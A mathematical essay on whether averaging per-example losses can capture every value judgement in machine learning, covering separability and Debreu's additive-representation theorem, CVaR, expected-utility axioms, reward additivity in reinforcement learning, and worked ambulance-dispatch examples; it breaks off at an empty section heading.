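# Can an average loss express every value judgement that matters in machine learning?

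## What an average loss is and what it means for it to express a judgement

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label or the beginning of a sentence into a guess at the next word. Training a model means choosing its parameters. In supervised learning, the most common setting, a developer starts with a loss function and a dataset of examples. Each example pairs an input with the output the model should have given, and the loss function gives a number for how bad the model's output is on one example. A training program then searches for parameters that make the average of those numbers, the average loss, small. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, observe that virtually all machine learning tasks rest on some loss function and that "good performance"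 typically means a small average loss.

People who use models have views about which errors they can accept. A hospital may accept many small misjudgements of risk but not a single large one. A regulator may care less about a bank's overall error rate than about how the errors are distributed across groups of applicants. Such a view is a value judgement, meaning a ranking of models by how acceptable their patterns of error are. Whether an average loss can express every such ranking depends partly on what "express" means.

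### From single losses to an average

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes an ambulance will need to reach a caller, and its loss on each call is the gap in minutes between the predicted and actual times. On five calls the model predicts 8, 12, 6, 15 and 11 minutes, and the ambulances take 8, 12, 6, 15 and 20. The list of its losses on these calls, (0, 0, 0, 0, 9), is called its loss profile on the dataset, and the average loss is 9/5 = 1.8 minutes. A second model whose predictions are all off by two minutes has the profile (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and an average loss of 2 minutes. The first model is better by average loss, even though one caller waited nine minutes longer than it predicted.

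In general notation, let $w$ stand for the parameters, $h(x;w)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss function. The average loss over $n$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ is

$$R_n(w) = \frac{\ell_1(w) + \ell_2(w) + \dots + \ell_n(w)}{n},$$

where $\ell_i(w) = \ell(h(x_i;w),\,y_i)$ is the loss on example number $i$.

Statisticians call $R_n$ the empirical risk. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, uses the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM) for choosing the $w$ that minimises $R_n$, and points out that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances. Language models are usually first trained by maximum likelihood, so this stage is also ERM. The loss on each next word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word.

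The developer cares about future inputs more than about the ones already collected. If $P$ is the probability distribution from which examples come, the quantity of real interest is the expected loss, or risk:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x;w),y)] = \int \ell(h(x;w),y)\,dP(x,y).$$

Nobody knows $P$, so $R_n$ stands in for $R$.

*Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) separates two choices in this objective: the individual loss, which measures the output on one example, and the aggregate loss, which combines the individual losses into one number. Developers usually choose the individual loss with some care and then average. Hu and colleagues found that earlier surveys of loss functions cover the individual loss and assume the average. An objective built this way is additive, meaning that it is a sum or average of terms, each of which can be computed without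 knowing the others.

### Why developers average

Much of the appeal of an average loss is computational. Computing $R_n$ takes one pass through the data, so twice the data takes twice the computation. Training also needs the gradient, the list of slopes that indicates how the objective changes as each parameter changes. Additivity helps more here, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The gradient of the loss on one randomly drawn example is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate, which averages out over many draws to the gradient for the full dataset. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small step against this estimate, draws again, and repeats. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018) dates the method to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951 and describes it as the de facto standard. When the number of examples per step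 stays fixed, each step takes about $n$ times less computation than a step with the full gradient, according to *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017). Other summaries of a loss profile offer no such shortcut. For instance, the largest loss in a random batch of ten tends to understate the largest loss in the dataset.

The other attraction is statistical. By the law of large numbers, the average loss of a fixed model on independently drawn examples settles down to its expected loss. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give the standard bound for the case where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

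$$|R - R_n| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\eta}}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, this bound allows a gap of about 0.14 with 100 examples and about 0.014 with 10,000. It holds for a model fixed before seeing the data, whereas training selects a model because it did well on that data. The theory therefore needs a stronger property, uniform convergence, under which the gap shrinks for all candidate models at once. Vapnik states that uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for ERM to approach the lowest achievable risk as the amount of data grows. Richer families of models need more data to reach the same gap.

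### Where the criterion came from

Holland and Tanabe trace the average back to the early eighteenth century, when the Bernoullis and Gabriel Cramer discussed in their letters a game that pays $2^K$ ducats if a coin first lands heads on toss $K$. The expected payout is $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$, which is infinite, yet it seems irrational to pay a large sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to average the logarithm of the payout instead. Defenders of average losses can similarly transform the losses before averaging them if the original average leads to the wrong judgement.

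Carl Friedrich Gauss applied the idea to errors of measurement, in a passage that Neyman (1956) quotes in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* to show that loss functions began with Laplace and Gauss. Gauss compared measurement to a game of chance in which the player can lose but never win, and took the risk of the game to be the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. He thought the size of the loss assigned to a given error was partly a matter of discretion. He chose the square of the error as the simplest function that is always positive, and remarked that Laplace's choice, the size of the error itself, was no less arbitrary. He took over the averaging, by contrast, as the ordinary way to estimate a risk.

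In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games provided a real argument for averaging. By their expected utility theorem, if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The theorem applies to machine learning if a model counts as a lottery over losses and the person judging the model accepts the axioms for patterns of error. Even then, it guarantees only that some function of the losses is the right thing to average.

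Abraham Wald made expected loss central to statistics, starting with a 1939 paper. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) describes a "weight function" that expresses how much worse one decision is than another when a given distribution is the true one. He treats this function as "a datum of the problem", which the statistician must supply. His risk is the expected value of that loss plus the expected cost of the observations. But Wald's loss applies to a whole decision, not to a single test example. As Holland and Tanabe note, his expectation averages over the samples that the statistician might have drawn. His framework does not require errors on different examples to be added together.

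The step to sums over examples came with pattern recognition. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the Perceptron, an early learning machine, in the late 1950s, and a 1962 proof showed that it reaches zero training errors whenever a linear rule can separate the two classes. In 1971 Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when error frequencies in a sample are close to error probabilities. In their setting the loss on a test example is 0 or 1, so its mean determines its whole distribution, and reporting only the mean leaves out nothing except which examples the errors fall on. Vapnik then generalised the problem to arbitrary losses, the work of Leslie Valiant and David Haussler made similar formulations common among computer scientists, and textbooks adopted them. With arbitrary losses, the mean can also leave out how the loss is distributed. For example, the losses (0, 0, 0, 0, 10) and (2, 2, 2,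 2, 2) have the same mean.

### The challenge to additivity

Weary Travelers' October 2023 machine learning blog post *Why do loss functions have to be additive, anyway?* grants that additive losses are easy to write, code and analyse, but asks why papers that otherwise strive for generality don't start from a loss on the whole dataset. Its main complaint is that "additivity implies fungibility". Errors become interchangeable, so one "whopper" counts the same as a hundred rounding errors, and people don't assess their own conduct or anyone else's that way.

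How many small errors equal one large error depends on the loss function. With the absolute error, a miss of ten minutes counts as much as ten misses of one minute; with the squared error, it counts as much as a hundred. A steeper function gives the large error even more weight, but as long as its loss is finite, enough small losses add up to more. The blog post concedes that non-linear losses are an attempt to prevent such trade-offs, but asserts without proof that they always fail somewhere. It also addresses the objection that an average loss of zero satisfies any standard, because every loss must then be zero (assuming that losses are never negative). Training often stops short of zero, and the error on new data almost never reaches it, so the choice of criterion still matters because it determines which errors remain.

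Another complaint concerns combinations of answers. An additive loss is like a quiz in which a grader marks each question separately and adds up the marks. A lawyer cross-examining a witness instead looks for statements that contradict each other, whether or not either is accurate in every detail. Marking each answer on its own cannot penalize a contradiction as such.

Holland (2020), in *Learning with risks based on M-location*, called the tacit emphasis on average performance "an important and non-trivial value judgment", one that may or may not suit a given task. Developers make this judgement mostly by default, since the standard optimisers in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries, amount to implementations of empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

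Holland and Tanabe list five situations in which minimising the average loss can give unsatisfactory results. Under extreme class imbalance, a classifier can achieve a low average loss by ignoring the small class. If one scan in a thousand contains a tumour, a classifier that always answers "no tumour" is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time but misses every tumour. A model with the best average can also perform poorly on under-represented groups, even when the dataset does not record ethnicity, gender or economic status. Decisions that are optimal on average may not withstand rare catastrophes. A model with an excellent average in training may fail badly once the data change. Finally, for estimating a mean, the ordinary sample mean is optimal by one standard measure, the worst-case average squared error over distributions with finite variance, but its guarantees deteriorate exponentially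 faster than those of more robust estimators as the required confidence rises.

Only some of these cases are objections to adding up losses. Changed data are a problem for any criterion that a developer computes on the old data, and the problem with the sample mean is how an estimate varies from one dataset to another. Imbalance, unfairness and rare catastrophe are relevant because each involves a disagreement about how much errors on some examples should count relative to errors on others. Different weights may be enough to handle some of those disagreements.

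### Three senses of "express"

An average loss can express a value judgement in three senses. In a strong sense, *same ranking*, for any two loss profiles, one has the lower average exactly when it ranks higher under the judgement. In a weaker sense, *same optimum*, the available model with the lowest average is also the one that ranks first under the judgement. In a practical sense, *found by training*, a training run with that objective actually ends at the model that ranks first under the judgement.

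The ambulance models and one more are enough to distinguish the three. Suppose a dispatcher judges models only by their largest loss, because a caller who waits far longer than expected may die.

| Model | Loss profile (minutes) | Average loss | Largest loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 | 1.8 | 9 | 16.2 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

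The dispatcher's order is C, B, A, and the order by average loss is C, A, B. The rankings differ, but C is best in both. Without C, the best model differs too, since A has the lower average loss and the dispatcher prefers B. Agreement on the best model therefore depends on which models are available. If there were agreement on the better of every possible pair of profiles, the rankings would be the same, because a ranking is a full set of pairwise choices.

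Suppose that one parameter takes the values 0, 1 and 2, which produce A, B and C in that order, and that the training program moves one step at a time, only when the step lowers the average loss. A run that starts at A stops there, because the step to B would raise the average from 1.8 to 2. It never reaches C, which has the lowest average loss and is the dispatcher's first choice, and it ends with the dispatcher's last choice. A run that starts at B steps to C. The outcome of real training also depends on more than the loss. Bottou and colleagues point out that the path of stochastic gradient descent is random even when the objective, the starting point and the step sizes are fixed, and that developers often deliberately stop a run before it reaches a minimum, because this tends to lower the expected loss.

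Changing the per-example loss can remove all of these discrepancies at once. If the program averages squared errors, it ranks the models C, B, A, as the dispatcher does, and a run that starts at A now moves through B to C. Holland and Tanabe leave open in general when a criterion under one loss reduces to an average under another. Agreement on three models does not settle the question even for the dispatcher. A model with the profile (0, 0, 0, 0, 3) has an average squared loss of 1.8, against 4 for B, but the dispatcher, who looks only at the largest loss, would still choose B. Whether any per-example loss could reproduce the dispatcher's ranking on every profile depends on separability, the condition that the ranking of losses on some examples does not depend on the losses on the others.

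## Which judgements a sum of separate losses can rank

The dispatcher's ranking by largest loss fails the separability condition. Suppose two ambulance models differ on only one call, where the first is off by 2 minutes and the second by 4. If both are exact on every other call, the dispatcher prefers the first. If both are off by 9 minutes on some other call, the dispatcher is indifferent, because the largest loss is 9 for both models. The dispatcher's preference therefore depends on a call where the models have equal errors. No sum of per-example losses can reproduce that, whatever function the developer applies to each loss.

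### Debreu's theorem

Economists faced the same problem in asking when a consumer's ranking of bundles of goods comes from adding up a separate value for each good. *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (Debreu 1959, published in a book in 1960) gave an answer.

The answer carries over to losses. A judge ranks all profiles $(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)$, where each loss can take any value in some interval. The ranking is complete (the judge can compare any two profiles), transitive (there are no cycles) and continuous (a strict preference survives small enough changes in the losses). At least three examples matter, in the sense that the loss on each of them can change the verdict. Under these conditions, there are continuous functions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ such that the judge always prefers the profile with the smaller total

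$$V(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) = f_1(\ell_1) + f_2(\ell_2) + \dots + f_n(\ell_n)$$

if and only if every subset of the examples is separable from the rest. A subset is separable when the judge's preference between two profiles that differ only on that subset stays the same whatever losses they share elsewhere.

The "only if" half takes one line. If two profiles $\ell$ and $\ell'$ agree outside a subset $S$, the shared terms cancel and

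$$V(\ell) - V(\ell') = \sum_{i \in S} \bigl(f_i(\ell_i) - f_i(\ell'_i)\bigr).$$

The shared losses do not appear on the right, so changing them cannot change which profile has the smaller total.

To prove the "if" half, we have to construct the functions from the judge's comparisons alone. Suppose there are three examples with losses $(a,b,c)$, and larger losses are always worse. We give the profile $(0,0,0)$ a badness of 0 and the profile $(a_1,0,0)$, where $a_1$ is a small loss, a badness of 1. By continuity, there are losses $b_1$ and $c_1$ for which the judge finds $(0,b_1,0)$ and $(0,0,c_1)$ exactly as bad as $(a_1,0,0)$. Separability then implies that $(a_1,b_1,0)$ and $(a_1,0,c_1)$ also tie, because they differ from $(0,b_1,0)$ and $(0,0,c_1)$ only in the shared loss on the first example. By the same reasoning, $(a_1,b_1,0)$ ties with $(0,b_1,c_1)$. We give these three profiles a badness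 of 2, and the judge can then find single losses $a_2$, $b_2$ and $c_2$ that are as bad as any of them.

Both $(a_2,b_1,0)$ and $(a_1,b_2,0)$ should have a badness of 3, so the ruler is consistent at this next mark only if they tie. They do, because each ties with $(a_1,b_1,c_1)$. The judge can get from $(a_1,b_2,0)$ to $(a_1,b_1,c_1)$ by exchanging $b_2$ for $b_1$ and $c_1$ together. From $(a_2,b_1,0)$, the judge can exchange $b_1$ for $c_1$ and then $a_2$ for $a_1$ and $b_1$ together. Separability permits each exchange because it leaves one loss unchanged. Further steps give the remaining whole-number marks, smaller starting units give the fractions, and continuity gives the values in between.

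With only two examples, there is no third loss to exchange through. Separability then requires little more than that smaller losses always be better, and many rankings that satisfy it cannot be expressed as sums. If the two losses are the axes of a plane, the additional requirement for a sum is that the axes can be stretched so that the lines of equal first loss, the lines of equal second loss and the indifference curves all become families of parallel straight lines. Debreu based his proof on a topological theorem about three such families. The ruler construction is closer to the algebraic approach, which Wakker (1988) considers preferable in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*.

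The continuity requirement excludes some judgements. A judge might compare models by their error on a cardiac arrest call and consider the other calls only to break exact ties. Every subset of calls is separable in this ranking, but even the smallest change on the cardiac call outweighs any change on the others. No numerical score can represent such a ranking, so a dataset-level objective would do no better than a sum.

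The functions $f_i$ are also nearly unique, because the only changes that preserve the ranking are multiplying all of them by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. Absolute error and squared error therefore never represent the same judgement. A developer who picks one of them has fixed how bad an error of any size is relative to an error of any other size.

### Curved per-example losses

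Debreu's functions need not be linear, which weakens the complaint by Weary Travelers that additivity makes errors interchangeable. A sum of absolute errors gives one error of 10 the same total as a hundred errors of 0.1, but squaring each error first makes the totals 100 and 1. The blog post's complaint is accurate for absolute errors, but it conflates adding losses with measuring each loss linearly.

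Under any finite loss curve, enough small errors can still add up to a large one, but a judge might hold that no number of them ever should. A sum can come close to that view on a dataset of fixed size. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the developer cubes each error. One error of 10 contributes 1,000, while errors of 1 on all the other 999 examples contribute 999, so the large error outweighs any combination of errors of 1 or less there. A larger dataset would require a steeper curve.

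The same device helps the dispatcher up to a point. Squared errors wrongly favoured the profile $(0,0,0,0,3)$ over $(2,2,2,2,2)$. Fourth powers give totals of 81 and 80, which matches the dispatcher's order. But if the first profile is $(0,0,0,0,2.1)$ instead, fourth powers fail too, and the developer needs at least the 33rd power. For any finite list of models whose largest losses all differ, some power reproduces the dispatcher's order. No single power works for every profile, because the dispatcher's ranking is not separable. High powers also make training harder, because nearly the whole gradient comes from the few worst examples, which a small random batch will usually miss.

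The functions can also differ between examples. A dispatch service could use a steep function for cardiac arrests and a shallow one for sprained ankles, and the objective would still be additive. Many complaints about class imbalance can be addressed this way. If the judge insists on anonymity, meaning that swapping the losses of two examples never changes the judgement, all the examples must share one function.

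A judgement can be additive even if its formula is not a sum. The likelihood that a language model assigns to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives each word, given the words before it. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum and reverses the order, so the model with the highest likelihood has the lowest total loss. Similarly, root-mean-square error ranks models in the same order as the sum of squared errors. Since the formula may be misleading, one has to test a judgement's comparisons for separability to find out whether it is additive.

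### A judgement no curve can reproduce

An inspector who averages only the two worst losses out of three cases is computing a small example of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. On the first two cases, one model has losses of $(4,0)$ and another has losses of $(3,2)$. Both have the same loss on the third.

| Shared third loss | Worst two for $(4,0)$ | Worst two for $(3,2)$ | Inspector prefers |
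|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | $(4,0)$ |
| 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 3 = 8 | $(3,2)$ |

Suppose the sum of some functions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ reproduced both preferences. The first row would require $f_1(4)+f_2(0) < f_1(3)+f_2(2)$, since $f_3(0)$ cancels. In the second row $f_3(5)$ cancels, which leaves the reverse inequality. The two inequalities cannot both hold, even if we curve the losses, weight the examples or give each example its own function.

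The ranking reverses because the third loss determines how many of the other two files the inspector reads. When the third loss is 0, the inspector reads both, so the sum of their losses matters. When it is 5, the third file takes one of the two places, so only the larger of the other two losses counts.

A defender of separability would point out to the inspector that the models do equally well on the third case, so the choice between them should depend on the other two. The inspector could reply that the point of reading the worst files is to find out how bad the service gets, and that a loss of 2 adds little to what the losses of 5 and 3 already show. The theorem doesn't settle whether the inspector is being unreasonable, but it does show that a developer who trains with a sum has accepted separability.

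The reversal means that no additive loss can reproduce the inspector's ranking, but one may still pick the inspector's favourite from a particular set of models. Plain losses work for a developer choosing only between the models in the first row, since 4 is less than 5. Squared losses work for the second row, since $16+0$ is more than $9+4$. Each curve gets the other row wrong, so the developer may have to know which models are available before choosing the curve.

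### Whether anonymity and monotonicity are enough

Separability is a demanding condition, and Coleman (2025), in *Total Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, claims to reach the same conclusion from a weaker one. His research began at the US Census Bureau, where analysts need to score a set of predictions, such as population estimates for many areas, with one number. He assumes that every area has the same loss function, with positive and finite values that grow as the prediction moves away from the truth. He also requires the total to be anonymous, and to be monotone, meaning that it increases when a loss increases.

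Coleman concludes from these assumptions that, up to increasing transformations, only three kinds of total are acceptable: the sum of the losses, their product, and a rank-weighted sum, which sorts the losses by size and gives each position a fixed positive weight. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If he were right, anyone who accepted anonymity and monotonicity would have to use an additive or rank-weighted total, and losses could interact only through their ranks.

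A counterexample with three losses is

$$T = L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_1L_2 + L_1L_3 + L_2L_3.$$

This total is anonymous, because swapping any two losses leaves it unchanged, and for positive losses it increases in each of them. It adds a charge for each pair of errors, as a judge might do who thinks that two late ambulances on one night strain a hospital more than two on separate nights. Compare the losses $(4,0)$ and $(1.75,1.75)$ on the first two examples:

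| Shared third loss | $T$ for $(4,0)$ | $T$ for $(1.75,1.75)$ | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 29.06 | $(4,0)$ |
| 50 | 254 | 231.56 | $(1.75,1.75)$ |

The total equals $(L_1+L_2)(1+L_3) + L_1L_2 + L_3$, so the third loss multiplies the sum of the first two losses but not their product. The pair $(4,0)$ has the larger sum, 4 against 3.5, and the pair $(1.75,1.75)$ has the larger product, 3.0625 against 0. The ranking switches once the third loss exceeds 5.125, because the difference in sums then outweighs the difference in products.

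No sum or product can produce this reversal, since both are separable for positive losses. No rank-weighted sum can produce it either. In all four profiles the third loss is the largest, and the first is at least as large as the second. Each example therefore keeps its rank and weight, so the term for the third loss cancels. This holds even if the analyst applies a nonlinear function to the losses before weighting them. Coleman's assumptions exclude a loss of exactly 0, but replacing 0 with 0.001 preserves the reversal, giving 29.01 against 29.06 and 254.06 against 231.56.

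The error is in the proof of Coleman's first theorem. He infers from anonymity that the operation combining two losses must be commutative, meaning that their order doesn't matter. He then asserts that addition and multiplication are the only commutative arithmetic operations, and adds rank-weighted sums to his list because sorting also makes the original order irrelevant. But infinitely many functions of several losses, including $T$, don't depend on the order of the losses. A total also need not come from repeating a single operation on two losses. His next proof, for monotonicity, checks that the totals on his list increase with each loss, but doesn't rule out other totals that do.

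Coleman correctly shows that a quantile, such as the median loss, violates monotonicity because it ignores how bad the worst losses are, and that the maximum violates it because it ignores every loss but the largest. He is also right that the geometric mean of percentage errors is a poor measure of accuracy, because a single perfect prediction makes the product zero, however bad the other predictions are. His two conditions, anonymity and monotonicity, are more than sufficient when each prediction is simply right or wrong. An anonymous total can then depend only on the number of errors, and a monotone one must increase with it, so every total that meets both conditions ranks models by error rate. When losses vary in size, separability has to be added as an assumption.

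### The parallel condition for probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which applies when a model counts as a lottery over losses, rests on four axioms. Three of them are completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity. The fourth, independence, has the same role as separability. Write $A \succsim B$ when the judge finds lottery $A$ at least as good as $B$, and $pA+(1-p)C$ for a lottery that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $C$ otherwise. The independence axiom is

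$$A \succsim B \iff pA+(1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB+(1-p)C$$

for all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. The common part $C$ corresponds to the losses that two profiles share.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom with a coin that has been tossed but not yet revealed. The judge chooses between $A$ and $B$ before seeing the coin, and gets that choice if it landed tails but $C$ if it landed heads. The choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so it seems sensible to choose as if it had.

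The inspector violates independence with the same numbers as before. Let $A$ be an even chance of losing 4 or 0, and let $B$ be an even chance of losing 3 or 2. Form two mixtures, one giving a two-thirds chance of $A$ and the other a two-thirds chance of $B$, each with a one-third chance of a fixed loss $C$. The inspector, who judges by the average over the worst two thirds of outcomes, prefers the mixture with $A$ when $C$ is 0 and the mixture with $B$ when $C$ is 5. Independence requires both rankings to match the inspector's ranking of $A$ and $B$ on their own, so at least one of them breaks the axiom.

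If all four axioms hold, the judge ranks models by the expected value of $f(L)$, with the same function $f$ for every example. A lottery over losses records how likely each loss is but not which example it falls on, so anonymity is part of the framework from the start. To treat cardiac calls differently, a developer would have to include the type of call in the outcome.

People often violate independence in choices about money. In one version of the Allais paradox, they first choose between a certain 1 million dollars and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, and many take the latter. In each choice, the two options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is 1 million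 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should not affect which option people prefer. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the paradox as a reason to doubt that independence suits risk-sensitive objectives. It also questions completeness, which requires every pair of options to be comparable, because some people consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable.

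A limit on an average can also produce preferences that no average loss expresses. Suppose a hospital wants the lowest average loss among models that raise false alarms on at most 5 per cent of patients. Model $A$ has a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. Model $B$ has a lower average loss but a rate of 8 per cent, so the hospital prefers $A$. Now suppose half the patients, chosen at random, go to a third model that never raises a false alarm. The overall rates fall to 2 and 4 per cent, so both combinations are acceptable. The hospital now prefers the one with $B$, which has the lower average loss, even though the third model is the same in both. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with this structure and a similar one in which continuity fails.

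Giving up independence creates a problem when the judge does not know which distribution is right, because the result can depend on whether the judge combines the possible distributions before or after evaluating them. Suppose a model's loss is certainly 0 under one theory of the future and certainly 10 under another, and the theories are equally likely. The expected loss is 5 in either order. The average over the worst half of outcomes is 0 under one theory and 10 under the other, which averages to 5, but it is 10 for the combined distribution. Among the ways of combining theories considered in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026), averaging the separate evaluations agrees with evaluating the combined distribution only for expected loss.

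### No interaction between scenarios

Wang and Yu (2026), in *Submodular Risk Measures*, characterise expected loss without mentioning preferences. They take two random losses $X$ and $Y$ and form $X \vee Y$, the larger of the two in each scenario, and $X \wedge Y$, the smaller. A score $\rho$ is submodular if

$$\rho(X \vee Y) + \rho(X \wedge Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$$

for all $X$ and $Y$, supermodular if the reverse inequality always holds, and modular if the two sides are always equal. An expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)]$ is modular, because in each scenario the larger and the smaller loss are just the two original losses in some order.

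Their theorem proves the converse under three conditions. The score must depend only on the probability distribution of the loss. It must be continuous, meaning that it changes very little if the loss changes very little in every scenario. And the probability space must be atomless, meaning that one can split any event of positive probability into less likely ones. Under these conditions, a score is modular exactly when it equals $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)]$ for some continuous function $\ell$.

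A score is modular if extra loss in one scenario raises it by the same amount whether or not another scenario has already become worse. If the score is submodular, the extra loss raises it by the same amount or less once the other scenario has become worse. (Wang and Yu state the inequality correctly, but their comment on it gives the opposite direction.) The inspector's score is submodular. If the other two losses are 5 and 0, a rise in the first loss from 0 to 4 takes the worst-two total from 5 to 9. If the other two are both 5, the same rise adds nothing. The total $T$ has the opposite interaction, since one more unit of $L_1$ adds $1+L_2+L_3$, which increases with the other losses.

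A finite test set is not atomless, because each example has a fixed share of the total, but an elementary argument works for it. We can start with a loss of 0 on every example and introduce the actual losses one at a time. If the losses don't interact, each one adds the same amount to the score as it would have added alone, so the final score is a constant plus one term per example. Unlike Debreu's theorem, this argument also works for two examples.

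Separability restricts only how a score ranks profiles, whereas modularity restricts its numerical values. The square of a sum ranks profiles exactly as the sum does when losses are non-negative, yet it contains products of losses. Similarly, variance and standard deviation always agree on which of two random losses is more spread out, but Wang and Yu prove that variance is submodular and standard deviation is not. Their counterexample sets $Y=0$ and lets $X$ be $-2$ or $2$ with probability one quarter each and 0 otherwise. The standard deviations of $X$ and $Y$ add up to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, while those of their pointwise maximum $X \vee Y$ and minimum $X \wedge Y$ add up to $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. An interaction in a score therefore shows that the underlying judgement is non-additive only if no rescaling of the total removes it.

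### Rewards added up over time

In reinforcement learning, the sum runs over time. The agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It receives a number called a reward after each step, and training adjusts it to increase the expected total reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising such a total. Debreu's theorem does not apply directly because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe, each step in a history has to begin in the state where the previous one ended, so steps cannot be combined freely.

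Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms provide a utility $u$ for every complete history. One could turn it into rewards by paying the agent the change in $u$ after each step, but the payment might then depend on everything that had happened so far. Bowling and colleagues ask when a Markov reward is enough, meaning one that depends only on the latest observation and action. They find that this requires exactly one more axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for a lottery over futures $A$ with the step $t$ placed before it, and let $\gamma$ be a discount between 0 and 1, which may depend on $t$. The judge must be indifferent between two lotteries:

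$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}A.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this describes a fair coin that decides between futures $A$ and $B$, one of which is delayed until after step $t$. The judge must be indifferent to which one is delayed, even if one is much better than the other.

Taking expected utilities on both sides and rearranging gives $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma u(B)$. The quantity on each side is thus the same for every future, and one can call it the reward $r(t)$. It follows that

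$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

and applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards.

The axiom rules out preferences about a later step that reverse depending on an earlier step. In an example that Bowling and colleagues take from earlier work, an agent has two states with two actions in each, and its designer approves of the policies that take different actions in the two states. The designer therefore wants action 2 in the second state if the agent took action 1 in the first, and action 1 if it took action 2. Multiplying later utility by a non-negative discount and adding a reward cannot reverse a preference. This is the same pattern as the inspector's reversal, except that the preference depends on an earlier step instead of the third loss. The usual remedy is to include the earlier action in the state.

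Bowling and colleagues use an example about risk to show how much adding information to the state can help. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. The designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for its variance. Always taking the 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while taking the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers its first reward. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend adding the missing information, here the first reward, to the state.

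That restores the best policy but not the designer's ranking of all the alternatives. With a penalty of 3, a guaranteed total of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed total of 1 is worth 1, but an even chance of either is worth $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, which is less than a guaranteed 0. Independence requires the even chance to rank above the guaranteed 0, because a guaranteed 1 does. The ranking therefore also violates independence, and no amount of memory changes that.

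Without the fifth axiom, a weaker condition still gives a compact formula. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume memorylessness, which means that the judge's preferences between futures from a given state do not depend on how the agent got there. A step followed by a lottery over futures is then better or worse in exactly the cases where the lottery alone is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique up to scale and a constant, so the two utilities must be related by

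$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(A), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

Each step has a reward and a multiplier on all later rewards. Bowling and colleagues' axiom keeps this multiplier at or below 1, and they show that without this limit the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. For a plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity.

The multiplier matters for an agent that can invest. Suppose its first step either earns 1 and leaves later utility unchanged, or earns nothing and multiplies later utility by 4. Its second step earns either 2 or 1. Judged separately, earning 1 is the better first step and earning 2 is the better second step, and together they give $1+2=3$. The two worse steps together give $0+4\times1=4$. Under a plain sum, the two better steps would always give a higher total than the two worse ones.

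All these restrictions concern the ranking of every possible history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward is trivial to write if the designer only wants one policy to come out best and that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is $+1$ whenever the agent does what the policy would do and $-1$ whenever it does not. But the designer has to know the right action in every state beforehand, and the reward measures only how often the agent departs from it, not how much harm each departure does.

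## Objectives that give severe losses extra weight

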